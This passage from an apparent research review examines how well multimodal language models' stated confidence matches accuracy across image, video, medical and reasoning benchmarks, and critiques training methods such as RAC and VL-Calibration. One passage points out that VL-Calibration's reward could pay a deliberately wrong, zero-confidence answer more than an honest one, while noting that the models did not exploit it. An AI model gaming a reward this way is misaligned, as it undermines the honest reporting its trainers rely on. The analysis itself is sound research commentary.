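| o1 | 72.7%; 0.204 | 66.2%; 0.271 | 40.3%; 0.470 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.9%; 0.225 | 62.3%; 0.342 | 40.8%; 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.0%; 0.161 | 69.7%; 0.248 | 44.3%; 0.443 |

All five models were much less accurate on adaptation, but only o3 kept its ECE below 0.1. Its mean confidence must have been at least 0.67 on perception and at most 0.51 on adaptation, so it stated clearly lower confidence on the harder questions. GPT-4.1 apparently stated about 96% or 97% confidence on all three kinds of question.

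This is good evidence that o3's confidence is lower on harder types of questions. It doesn't show whether o3's confidence is lower on the adaptation questions it got wrong than on those it got right, because the benchmark results include ECE but no AUROC. Still frames also don't test everything that matters in video. Xuan and colleagues note that they did not study temporal grounding (locating when something happens).

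### Does reasoning with images improve calibration?

Xuan and colleagues conclude that it does, and they still make this claim in the abstract of the version published in November 2025. Their evidence comes from two closed OpenAI models. As they acknowledge, OpenAI has not published enough about how it trained the models to show what sets them apart.

On MMMU-Pro, o3's ECE was 0.198 lower than o1's, but its accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points higher, so higher accuracy does not explain most of the difference. On the same test, o4-mini also had a lower ECE than o1, even though it was less accurate. Both o3 and o4-mini must have stated lower confidence than o1.

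Higher accuracy, rather than lower stated confidence, explains the apparent benefit of reasoning in text for Kimi-VL. The Thinking version had a lower ECE than the Instruct version in five of seven comparisons (counting the three kinds of video question separately). In all five, the gain in accuracy was at least as large as the drop in ECE.

o3 also states lower confidence on questions without images, which suggests that image reasoning is not the cause. On the text version of IsoBench mathematics, five models, including o1, had an ECE of 0.007 or 0.008, while o3's was 0.075. A model that answers almost every question correctly can only have a high ECE if it is underconfident, so o3's stated confidence was probably too low on these easy problems.

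In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same caution on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems without images. They also tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the test has 2,500 questions by subject experts, and 14% of them require understanding a diagram or figure. The error here is root-mean-square calibration error, and all values are percentages.

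| Model, April 2025 | Hard test: accuracy | Hard test: confidence | Hard test: error | Error with random confidence | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 96.7 | 84 | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 | 96.9 | 99 | 3 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 | 96.2 | 100 | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 | 96.4 | 100 | 4 |

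For the random confidence column, the researchers kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. On the hard test, o3's stated confidence did not score significantly better than the random numbers, and the other models' stated confidence scored much worse. o3's stated numbers were spread almost evenly across the range and had no strong visible relationship with accuracy. On a test where most answers are wrong, stating lower numbers is enough to reduce calibration error.

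On GSM8K, that habit gave o3 the highest error of the four models. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, its error fell from 24 to 9 because it stopped stating values of 50% or less, though it still did not give the explanations. A calibration result that changes this much with a small edit to the prompt is weak evidence of a lasting ability.

On at least some tests, o3's stated confidence was not random. Its ECE on MMMU-Pro was 0.047, far below the roughly 0.31 that random numbers would have produced. Its average confidence was also higher on easy tests than on hard ones. But o3 could have achieved both results just by estimating how difficult each kind of question was.

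The two models that reason with images, o3 and o4-mini, also differ in calibration. On MathVision, o4-mini's ECE was almost three times o3's, and on GSM8K its stated confidence averaged 99%. Comparing different models can't separate the effect of the image tools from the effects of other differences in training. A researcher could test the proposed explanation by running one model with its image tools on and off and comparing ECE and AUROC on the same questions.

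### Medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues presented *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* at the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. The paper describes a way to question a model about its answer, which they tested on four small open models using 1,179 closed questions from three medical datasets.

1. The model answers and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The prompt warns that it "will be punished" for a wrong answer with high confidence.
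2. A second prompt tells the model that its answer seems wrong, and the model replies.
3. A separate language model, Llama 3 8B, reads the question, answer, confidence and reply, then sets the final confidence.

These are averages over the three datasets.

| Model | ECE: plain prompt | ECE: questioning | AUROC: plain prompt | AUROC: questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
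| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

ECE fell by about 40% on average, but the final confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Llama 3 8B sets these scores, so they are no longer the medical model's own stated confidence. Llama 3 8B takes only text, so it cannot check whether the answer fits the scan.

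A simpler method sometimes did as well at ranking. Asking MedVLM-R1 for several guesses with probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.61, slightly above the questioning method, but also a higher ECE, 0.20. The same prompt failed on LLaVA-Med, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500 on every dataset, probably because the stated confidence never varied.

LLaVA-Med was more overconfident than the general models, so Du and colleagues suggest that training on medical data may harm calibration. But MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four models with the plain prompt.

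In April 2026, Byun and colleagues also asked whether larger models are better calibrated. For this comparison, they measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers instead of using stated confidence. Within the same model family, the larger model had lower calibration error in 8 of 15 comparisons and higher error in 7.

#### Training a model to state better numbers

In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B and MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, each on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA. They then tested both models on new questions from that benchmark and from two others.

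For each training question, they created four versions by combining the original or a black image with the original or altered answer options. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became its target confidence. The training loss has four parts:

- a Brier term that rewards confidence close to this share;
- an anchor term that pulls confidence toward 50%, to stop it from collapsing to extreme values;
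- an alignment term that makes changes in confidence between versions match changes in accuracy;
- a term that keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

Each cell shows the value before and after training. The last column shows the Brier skill score after training, calculated from the published averages. A score of zero means the model's stated confidence scored the same as a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy.

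| Model and test | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy | Skill after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, OmniMedVQA | 0.146; 0.184 | 0.219; 0.111 | 0.628; 0.926 | 0.705; 0.805 | 0.29 |
| MedGemma, PMC-VQA | 0.445; 0.097 | 0.445; 0.243 | 0.533; 0.640 | 0.455; 0.463 | 0.02 |
| MedGemma, MedXpertQA | 0.656; 0.184 | 0.617; 0.257 | 0.486; 0.514 | 0.238; 0.234 | −0.43 |
| Qwen, OmniMedVQA | 0.381; 0.136 | 0.381; 0.143 | 0.567; 0.884 | 0.587; 0.660 | 0.36 |
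| Qwen, PMC-VQA | 0.504; 0.058 | 0.503; 0.216 | 0.517; 0.703 | 0.488; 0.490 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 0.790; 0.314 | 0.786; 0.278 | 0.501; 0.487 | 0.198; 0.194 | −0.78 |

The first row shows why ECE alone can mislead. MedGemma's ECE got worse on the benchmark it was trained on, but its Brier score halved and its AUROC rose to 0.926. The anchor term probably caused the higher ECE. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the Brier term has weight $\lambda$, the first two terms together are lowest at

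$$c = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\times 0.5.$$

For MedGemma, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so these two terms alone would keep confidence between 40% and 60%. The alignment term spreads the confidence values out again, but it may not fully undo the pull toward the middle. That would make the model underconfident on a test where it gets 80% right. Platt scaling could correct this.

The improvement in ranking mostly did not carry over to the other benchmarks. MedGemma's AUROC was 0.926 on new questions from OmniMedVQA, 0.640 on PMC-VQA and no better than chance on MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning. The model may have learned which kinds of OmniMedVQA question it tends to get right, which would help little on other benchmarks.

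On MedXpertQA, both trained models scored worse than if they had always stated their overall accuracy as their confidence, even though their ECEs had fallen by more than half. Their stated confidence was lower than before, but it was still too high and did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

The new loss also explains only part of Qwen's improvement. When Senoglu and colleagues trained ConfTuner, the existing Brier-based method, on the same questions, it had an AUROC of 0.860 and a Brier score of 0.148 on OmniMedVQA, close to the new method's 0.884 and 0.143. ConfTuner's ECE was lower than the new method's, at 0.068. The new method had a clearer advantage on the other two benchmarks, mostly in ECE and Brier score.

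*Separating Capability from Confidence* (September 2026) warns that training a medical model to answer and to state confidence at the same time may interfere with learning the answers and push confidence toward values near 0% or 100%. Its method, DualRead, leaves the trained model unchanged and reads confidence from the model's internal activations instead of from a number the model writes. With two vision-language models, this gave better calibration and discrimination than stated confidence.

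### Leading models in 2026

Humanity's Last Exam is the main public source of calibration figures for recent leading models. Scale's program extracts a stated confidence from each reply, and o3-mini grades the answer. An encyclopedia article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists Scale's scores by model name as of 1 May 2026, and an earlier copy of the article lists them as of 18 February.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Date of figures |
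|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | May 2026 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6% | 50% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | February 2026 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | February 2026 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | May 2026 |

These errors are much lower than o1's 83% in 2025, but higher accuracy accounts for much of the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 38 percentage points more accurate than o1, and its calibration error was 32 points lower. Its error could have fallen this much even if it stated higher confidence than o1.

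However, calibration error doesn't depend on accuracy alone. By fall 2026, the lowest calibration error on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 20%, from a model with 46.5% accuracy. That model's mean confidence was roughly 67% or less. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same accuracy, but its mean confidence could have been as high as about 97%. The most accurate model got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39%.

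These figures are root-mean-square errors, so they are not directly comparable with the ECEs from image benchmarks. Scale's program also appears to give values about two points too low. In the 2025 results for o4-mini, o3-mini and o1, the reported error is smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is impossible if the error is calculated correctly.

The way Scale and its partners chose the questions also makes models look overconfident. A question could enter the test only if several leading models of the time failed it, though the rule was looser for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 30 wrong. On a test made only of those 30 questions, the model would still state 70% confidence but get every answer wrong. This effect is strongest for the models used in the selection and probably weaker for newer ones.

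Wrong reference answers make models appear more overconfident. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The test's creators partly replicated that finding and have since launched a version that they keep correcting.

The test is also a weak measure of calibration on visual questions, because 86% of its questions don't need an image. A model could be badly calibrated on the other 14% and still have a respectable overall score. Reporting calibration error separately for image and text questions would show whether this happens.

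Most of the available figures for the newest models measure accuracy. Scale Labs reports 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its leaderboard overview lists 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon on a version called Diamond and 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the test of everyday inference from images and video. Neither page gives calibration errors for these results. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently 18 recent models answered, which is different from how confident the models said they were. The five best averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

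The newest closed models in Xuan and colleagues' image and video results are o3 and o4-mini, both released in April 2025. The medical studies by Du, Byun and Senoglu and their colleagues tested only open models with at most 38 billion parameters. The ECEs from these studies may not hold for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the current Claude models.

There is even less evidence on audio. The study of incoherence-adjusted semantic volume used a stated-confidence prompt for audio as well as images and video, but no audio comparison on the scale of Xuan and colleagues' work on images has become a standard reference. Scale's AudioMultiChallenge tests spoken dialogue over several turns, and in fall 2026 its overview listed 60.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 58.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It listed no calibration error for either, so users can't judge from these scores how far to trust either model's stated confidence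 about audio.

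## Whether the stated number depends on the image and the reasoning

A model can be well calibrated just by stating its usual success rate for each kind of question. If that rate is 70% for counting questions, the model will still state 70% when someone blurs the photograph of the mugs beyond recognition, or when its own reasoning counts a mug twice, and a test on clear photographs can't reveal this.

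Researchers can test whether a model's stated confidence depends on the image or the reasoning by changing either one while keeping the question the same. They also need to measure how accuracy changes, because confidence should fall only as much as the chance of being right does. For example, if a model can still count the mugs in a slightly blurred photograph just as accurately, its stated confidence should not fall.

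### Corrupted photographs

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 everyday questions about images, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks. The models received each image clean and with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five strengths. The researchers graded all 3,700-plus answers by hand.

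On the everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the images got worse, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model at every corruption strength. The gap widened more clearly on the tricky questions, where ECE rose with all three kinds of corruption.

One photograph showed a sheep with a tag on its ear. GPT-4V identified the tag in the clean version with 95% confidence. With mild noise added, it reported nothing unusual, also with 95% confidence. Stated confidence did sometimes change with image quality. Claude correctly identified the location of a bridge in Kyoto from a photograph, but with heavy blur it answered Lake Como in Italy. Its confidence fell as the blur increased, though never below 60%.

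These averages exclude questions that a model declined to answer because the image was too distorted, since the researchers recorded neither correctness nor confidence for them. If a model declines in the cases where it would have stated 20% confidence, the average over its remaining answers stays high. Average confidence can therefore stay stable even if the model detects some of the damage. Refusals also leave fewer answers, which increases the upward bias in ECE.

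The small model that Ferdous tested on photographs of food had no option to refuse, and its stated confidence barely changed when its accuracy fell sharply in dark photographs. Its average token probability fell by only 0.057 between the clean and the darkest photographs. In moderate darkness, token probability separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.92 against 0.61, based on eight errors). In the darkest photographs, neither separated them well (AUROC 0.62 and 0.68, respectively).

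### A flat line that is not stated confidence

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added increasing noise to the parts of an image that held the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply and confidence hardly moved. They describe the flat line as the model's self-reported certainty, but they calculated it from token probabilities:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_{t,i}\right)$$

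Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $p_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th highest probability at step $t$. With $k=2$, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. Higher values therefore mean that the model is surer of its next token. (The paper's text says the opposite, but its training reward treats higher values as more confident.)

The result shows that the model's token-level confidence stayed about the same when the evidence was damaged, but not what number the model would have written if asked. The score also averages over the whole reply, so it includes many tokens unrelated to the image.

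Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rewarding it for being less confident on the noisy image and for being confident only when it was right. The table shows how much the score changed from the original image. The score has no fixed scale, so these changes are not percentages.

| Change to the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Occlusion | −0.24 | −1.13 |
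| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Training made the score much more sensitive to the image but hardly improved its calibration. On MathVision's original images, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, which could explain the whole improvement.

Confidence can also be high when an answer hardly depends on the image. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examines the fifth of answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, a test designed to provoke visual mistakes, 25% to 30% of these answers were both wrong and above the model's median token confidence, for most models. But a confidence score unrelated to correctness would give the same result if 50% to 60% of this group were wrong, because half of all answers are above the median by definition.

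### Training confidence to fall with image quality

In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026) introduce RAC, which adds two penalties on stated confidence to reinforcement learning. The first applies when confidence in a right answer is less than 0.05 above confidence in a wrong answer to the same question. The second applies when confidence on a corrupted image is not far enough below confidence on the clean one, and the required gap grows with the corruption.

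The table gives averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last two columns add accuracy and ECE to estimate mean confidence.

| Model and training | Clean: accuracy; ECE | Severe: accuracy; ECE | Clean: sum | Severe: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B, correctness only | 0.437; 0.354 | 0.436; 0.364 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, RAC | 0.552; 0.303 | 0.533; 0.320 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
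| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correctness only | 0.527; 0.319 | 0.500; 0.342 | 0.846 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, RAC | 0.590; 0.287 | 0.568; 0.302 | 0.877 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correctness only | 0.630; 0.323 | 0.618; 0.340 | 0.953 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RAC | 0.643; 0.270 | 0.624; 0.294 | 0.913 | 0.918 |

Severe corruption lowered accuracy by at most 0.027, presumably because many of the questions could still be answered from the text or from what remained of the image. A calibrated model would therefore have lowered its confidence only slightly. The 7B model was badly overconfident on both clean and corrupted images, and corruption contributed little to its overconfidence.

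RAC reduced ECE for all three models, but on this estimate it did not make confidence depend more on image quality. The sum of accuracy and ECE is nearly the same for clean and severely corrupted images, both with and without RAC. For the 7B model, confidence seems to have fallen by about 0.04 on both clean and corrupted images. For the other two, the sum rose, so their lower ECE came from higher accuracy. If the models are underconfident in places, these sums are only upper limits on mean confidence, so the published averages can't establish whether RAC made confidence more dependent on image quality.

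The second penalty is also flawed in principle, because it requires lower confidence on the corrupted image even when the model can still read the relevant part perfectly well.

### Noise on a single object

Corrupting a whole photograph may leave the important object readable or damage only the background. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, put noise only on the object that a question was about. An object detector found it and a segmentation model traced its outline. They picked a target confidence $c$ from 0% to 100%, then added noise inside the outline in

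$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right)$$

steps, rounded to a whole number. A target of 100% meant a clean object and a target of 0% meant the maximum noise. They trained models to state the target, then trained them further to prefer $c$ to $100\% - c$. The second stage teaches nothing at a target of 50%, where the two numbers are the same.

The targets measure the noise in the image, not the chance that the answer is right. If a model can still recognize a steak after 40% of the noise steps, the target is 60%, even though the model may be almost certain to answer correctly. The training can therefore teach a model to lower its confidence when an object is hard to see, but it doesn't ensure that answers given with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time.

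Results on unmodified images were mixed. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is in a photograph. On its hardest version, ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.129 for InternVL2-8B and from 0.477 to a still very high 0.395 for Qwen2-VL-7B. Zhao and colleagues took the option with the highest stated confidence as the model's answer, and by that rule Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 4% to 72%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the 4% probably reflects ties or unreadable replies more than failures to recognize objects.

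The location of the noise seemed to matter. Qwen2-VL's calibration did not improve when the researchers trained it on images with noise spread over the whole image, or on the original data without noise. They did not measure how hiding an object in a test image changed the trained models' stated confidence, so the gains on POPE are only indirect evidence that confidence depends on what is visible in the image.

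### VL-Calibration, step by step

VL-Calibration, the method by Xiao and colleagues that asks for separate visual and reasoning confidence, trains a model as follows.

1. **Two scores.** The model describes the image, reasons and answers. It then rates its description and its reasoning, each from 0 to 10.
2. **One combined confidence.** A program divides the scores by 10 and takes their harmonic mean. For visual confidence $v$ and reasoning confidence $r$, this is $\Phi = 2vr/(v+r)$.
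3. **A visual target.** The program uses token probabilities to estimate how reliable the description is.
4. **A reward.** Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, a combined confidence close to the correctness label, and a visual confidence close to the visual target.

With visual confidence of 0.9 and reasoning confidence of 0.3, the harmonic mean is

$$\Phi = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 + 0.3} = 0.45.$$

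The ordinary average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.60. The harmonic mean, 0.45, is closer to the lower score, which makes sense because one failed step is usually enough to make the answer wrong. But if 0.9 were the chance of reading the image correctly and 0.3 the chance of then reasoning correctly, the chance of success would be their product, 0.27. The harmonic mean is never below the product, so for the combined number to be calibrated, the two scores generally have to be lower than those probabilities. A visual confidence of 0.9 therefore should not be read as a 90% chance that the description is right.

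The visual target combines two measurements. The first, $D$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token probabilities with the original image and those with 80% of the image masked, averaged over the description. It is large when the image strongly affects the wording. The second, $H$, is the average entropy of the token probabilities, which is low when the model is sure of its wording. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the certainty score is

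$$S = \ln\frac{D}{H}.$$

Suppose the model is about to write the number of mugs in an image. It gives "five" a probability of 0.9 with the full image and 0.3 with the masked one, and we treat all other words as a single alternative. Then $D = 0.79$, $H = 0.33$ and $S = 0.89$. If "five" still had a probability of 0.88 with the masked image, $D$ would be only 0.002 and $S$ would be −5.1. The word would still have a probability of 0.9 with the full image, but most of that certainty would not come from the image.

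The program converts $S$ into a target between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the values for the other descriptions in the same training batch. An average description gets 0.5, and one a standard deviation above average gets 0.73. Even if every description in the batch were right, many would get targets below 0.5. The signal still contains information about accuracy. When Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 descriptions, the certainty score separated good ones from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

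With the published weights, the reward for a reply with correctness label $y$ and visual target $s$ is

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4(v - s)^2.$$

For the example above with a visual target of 0.7, a right answer earns 1 − 0.605 − 0.016 = 0.38 and a wrong one earns −0.42.

The weight of 2 creates an incentive that RLCR, the earlier method with a Brier reward, avoids. Leave out the visual term, which the model can satisfy either way. An answer with chance $p$ of being right and an honest combined confidence then earns on average

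$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. At $p = 0.3$ it is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with a combined confidence of 0 earns 0. Accuracy rose during training, so the models did not exploit this on a large scale.

### What the training achieved

The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
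| None | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one score | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| RLCR, two scores | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Two scores and the visual target | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full VL-Calibration | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Full VL-Calibration also adjusts the training penalty on individual words in the description by up to 10%, depending on how certain each word was.

ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, but accuracy rose by 0.211, which accounts for much of the drop. The rise in AUROC from 0.524 to 0.763 is better evidence that confidence became more informative. RLCR had already achieved most of both gains. Asking for two scores by itself made almost no difference, so the remaining improvement came from the visual target and the word-level adjustment.

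Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with figures, and asked the same questions.

| Model | Confidence with image | Confidence without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.926 | 0.698 |
| RLCR | 0.937 | 0.532 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 |

This is the clearest evidence so far that training can make stated confidence depend on the image. The original model was still about 70% confident without an image. However, a missing image is easy to detect, and a model can lower its confidence in response without assessing whether it has read a particular image correctly. In a harder test, the researchers hand-labeled 1,000 replies by whether the model had read the image correctly. The original model gave high visual confidence for both correct readings and misreadings, while the trained model gave clearly lower visual confidence for the misreadings.

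### Changing the reasoning trace

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether confidence depends on the reasoning trace, using Qwen3-VL and its VL-Calibration version. They divided each trace into a visual description, reasoning and an answer, then replaced one part and kept the others. For each version of the trace, they recorded the probability of every confidence score from 0 to 10. They then compared these distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The table shows how often the divergence was at most 0.1 for the 4B models on four mathematics benchmarks.

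| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Visual description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

These figures suggest that calibration training made confidence less dependent on the trace. But the model that wrote the replacement descriptions was told to stay consistent with the image and keep the same answer, and the replacement reasoning also had to keep the same answer. If the old and new descriptions are both accurate, confidence should not change. The answer swaps are a better test because a new answer usually contradicts the trace, but the comparison is still uneven because VL-Calibration scores the description and the reasoning, not the answer directly.

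A large change in confidence can also fall below the cutoff. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the score 9 and 0.1 to the score 0, and a swap changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is still below 0.1, but the expected confidence has fallen from 0.81 to 0.54.

In a second experiment, the researchers blocked the model's attention to part or all of its trace, but not to its answer, while it produced its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the trace, then rose again when they hid all of it.

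The third experiment tested the effect of phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's traces and 57.2% of those from the trained model, VL-Calibration-4B. The researchers cut each trace just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence that followed, attached the model's original final answer to both versions, and measured confidence. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for VL-Calibration-4B, with no general tendency to fall.

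Confidence should not necessarily fall after "wait", because the word may introduce a correction that makes the final answer more likely to be right. The trained model's confidence also changed more often than the original's, which does not fit the idea that training made it ignore the trace.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turned these experiments into a measure with two forms. Both use the expected confidence $\mu$, which is the mean of the scores from 0 to 10, weighted by their probabilities and divided by 10.

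The self score compares confidence with the model's own trace visible and with all of it masked:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \text{average of } \big[\mu(\text{trace visible}) - \mu(\text{trace masked})\big]$$

If confidence is 0.86 with the trace and 0.84 without it, that question contributes +0.02.

The pair score compares a good trace with one that contains a single error:

$$\text{TGS-pair} = \text{average of } \big[\mu(\text{good trace}) - \mu(\text{bad trace})\big]$$

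The researchers compute this separately for errors in the description, the reasoning and the answer, then average the three. A large model wrote the good traces after being given the correct answers. A smaller model altered a visual detail or inserted a mistake in the reasoning, and a simple program changed the answers. This produced 18,295 pairs for each type of error from ten benchmarks.

The table gives averages over those benchmarks, with 95% intervals for the new scores.

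| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.537 | 0.432 | 0.043 (0.033 to 0.053) | 0.059 (0.052 to 0.066) |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.764 | 0.116 | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.013) | 0.053 (0.045 to 0.063) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.561 | 0.402 | 0.079 (0.065 to 0.095) | 0.084 (0.076 to 0.091) |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.768 | 0.081 | −0.018 (−0.029 to −0.005) | 0.065 (0.050 to 0.078) |

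In the 4B model, calibration training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.432 to 0.116, while the self score fell from 0.043 to −0.012. Yang and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is largely independent of the reasoning trace and that calibration training can make it even less dependent on the trace.

### Does a self score near zero mean the model ignores its reasoning?

The self score fell after training, since the intervals before and after do not overlap. At 4B, the new value is indistinguishable from zero, so it does not show that hiding the trace raises confidence in general. The 8B result is slightly but clearly negative.

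A model with ideal confidence would also have a self score of zero. Suppose including the trace raises confidence from 0.6 to 0.9 on half the questions, where the reasoning is sound, and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.3 on the other half, where it is flawed. The trace changes confidence by 0.3 every time, but the average change is zero. The same is true of any model that is calibrated both with and without the trace, however much its confidence on each question depends on the trace, because including the trace doesn't change how often the answers are right. The original model's positive score may only mean that writing out the reasoning made an overconfident model more overconfident. Reporting the change separately for right and wrong answers would show whether the trace helps the model tell them apart or just raises its confidence in both.

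Masking also creates an unnatural input, since these models did not learn to rate answers whose reasoning was present in the text but masked from attention. Hiding 75% of the trace leaves scattered fragments, which may lower confidence because they look like a broken reply. Hiding all of it leaves a clean question and answer, which could explain why confidence recovers. The model still has access to the image and the question in every condition. If it estimates its chance of being correct directly from those, its confidence can be well founded without depending on the written trace.

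The pair score is positive for all four models and every interval excludes zero, so on average the models stated lower confidence when a trace contained an error. The difference is small, but the altered descriptions and reasoning also typically differ from the originals in fewer than 2% of their words. When another vision-language model was asked to pick the version with the error, it succeeded in only 72% to 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When the error is in the description or reasoning, the final answer is also still correct, so the error should have little effect on the confidence of a model that rates only its answer.

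The strongest evidence for the researchers' concern comes from two benchmarks outside the main averages. On GQA, which has questions about everyday photographs, VL-Calibration lowered the 8B model's pair score from 0.145 to 0.011, so its confidence almost stopped responding to the inserted errors. The model's AUROC went from 0.61 to 0.60. At 4B, ECE got slightly worse on both GQA and the general test MM-Vet. Much of what the models learned about their own reliability apparently applied only to questions like those in training, as one would expect if they had learned how often they succeed on each kind of question.

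All of these models are small and closely related. The only one outside the Qwen3-VL family, InternVL3.5-8B, uses a Qwen3 language model. Its results were similar, with a self score of 0.046 and a pair score of 0.069, but this is weak evidence of how larger models from other developers would score.

A more direct test would compare the confidence a model states for different answers to the same question about the same image. If a model answers the mug question 20 times and is right 12 times, each right answer can be paired with each wrong one, giving 96 pairs. A model that has only learned how hard such questions are will do no better than chance at giving the right answer in a pair higher confidence, because the difficulty is the same for all 20 answers. Cui and colleagues use such pairs in training, but their evaluation reports only accuracy, ECE and Brier scores, which don't measure how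 well confidence ranks answers to a single question.
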